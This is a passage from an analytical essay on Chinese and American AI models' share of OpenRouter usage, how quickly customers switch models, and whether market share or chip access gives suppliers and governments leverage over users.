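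Smaller changes deserve much less trust. Yicai Global reported that Chinese models' tokens fell 6.7% in the week to 22 November, while OpenRouter's total rose 8.2%. From these numbers, the minimum Chinese share fell from 61% to 53% in a week. A week later it was at least 66%. It's more likely that some Chinese models dropped out of the top nine and others entered than that customers left Chinese models and came back, because open-weight models' share was higher at the end of the month than at the start.

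The apparent growth also depends on the starting point. Chu cites a CNBC figure that Chinese models had 6% to 13% of use on OpenRouter in February, which would make growth since then look very fast. But that figure is hard to reconcile with another report that Chinese models were ahead of American ones in early March. The CNBC figure may cover a narrower group of customers.

Even a reliable trend shows only the direction of change. A rising Chinese share doesn't show that China is ahead, because that share may still be smaller than another country's.

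### From share to leverage

Governments mostly care about market share because they expect it to give them power over the people who use the product. A high share gives them that power only if customers would find it hard to switch and the supplier or its government can cut them off.

Switching models looks easy. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel data in which models have a half-life of six weeks and most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic kept halving every six weeks, 5% would be left after half a year.

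OpenRouter's customers are just as restless. Tunguz (2025), an investor who analysed the platform's data, found that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, keeping 40% to 50%, while DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini kept 25% to 35%. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, compares models with other products after five months:

| Product | Customers left after five months |
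|---|---|
| Business software | About 90% |
| Facebook and Instagram | About 80% |
| AI models | From under 10% to about 40% |
| Typical mobile game | A few per cent |

Spending can also shift quickly between companies. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) looked at customers' spending on those two companies' models. In the week after Google released Gemini 4 Neon, Google's share of the combined total rose by more than 10 percentage points, to 51.5%.

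These figures exaggerate how easily the whole market would switch, since people use routers partly because they want to change models. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for a regulated task will move more slowly. Large customers also spread their work across many models, so they can lose one without much trouble. The edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covering April found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average, and that customers for open models had no loyalty to particular labs.

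There is a bigger gap in this evidence. A customer who leaves a model may move to a newer one from the same developer, or from the same country. OpenRouter's top five shows how much difference this makes:

| Rank | Week to 6 September 2026 | 5–11 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tencent Hy4 preview | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| 2 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash |
| 3 | Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
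| 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version) | StepFun Step 5 Preview |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (April version) | Tencent Hy4 preview |

Only two of the five models stayed on the list for those five weeks. Three of the four developers stayed, because DeepSeek replaced its own older models. The list had four Chinese models in September and five in October, so its makeup by country barely changed. Customers can therefore switch models every month and still depend on the same country for years.

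To measure that dependence, OpenRouter could take the customers who mainly used Chinese models in June and count how many still did in November. Price changes offer another test, because if a supplier can raise its prices without losing customers, they probably can't leave easily. DeepSeek raised prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August, according to Chu, and its tokens on OpenRouter were growing fast by October. But this isn't a clean test, because DeepSeek had released a new model in the meantime and customers could buy its open-weight models from other companies at other prices.

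Hardware is much slower to change. Chips last for years, and switching suppliers can fail, as it did when DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei chips. Even in Rhodium Group's looser scenario, the American lead in computing power takes three years to fall from 7 times to between 3 and 5 times.

However, access to hardware can change faster than the stock. In Rhodium Group's stricter scenario, enforcement raises the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Much of the increase comes from Chinese companies losing access to chips they rent, smuggle or import under licence, which doesn't require building anything new in the United States.

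| What the customer depends on | Time to replace it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | Often weeks | The company that runs it, but not the developer |
| Closed-weight model | Often weeks, if a rival is good enough | The developer or its government |
| Rented American chips | Probably months | The cloud company or the US government |
| Chips the customer owns | Years | Nobody easily, though suppliers can refuse to sell more |

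The replacement times are rough, and a customer with specialised software could need much longer. Still, the table helps explain why a small share can bring more control than a large one. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline days after its launch, when it can't have had much of the market. Goujon and colleagues attribute the shutdown to US export controls, imposed after somebody found a way around the model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model had nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens in November, but neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could have shut down its American-run copies.
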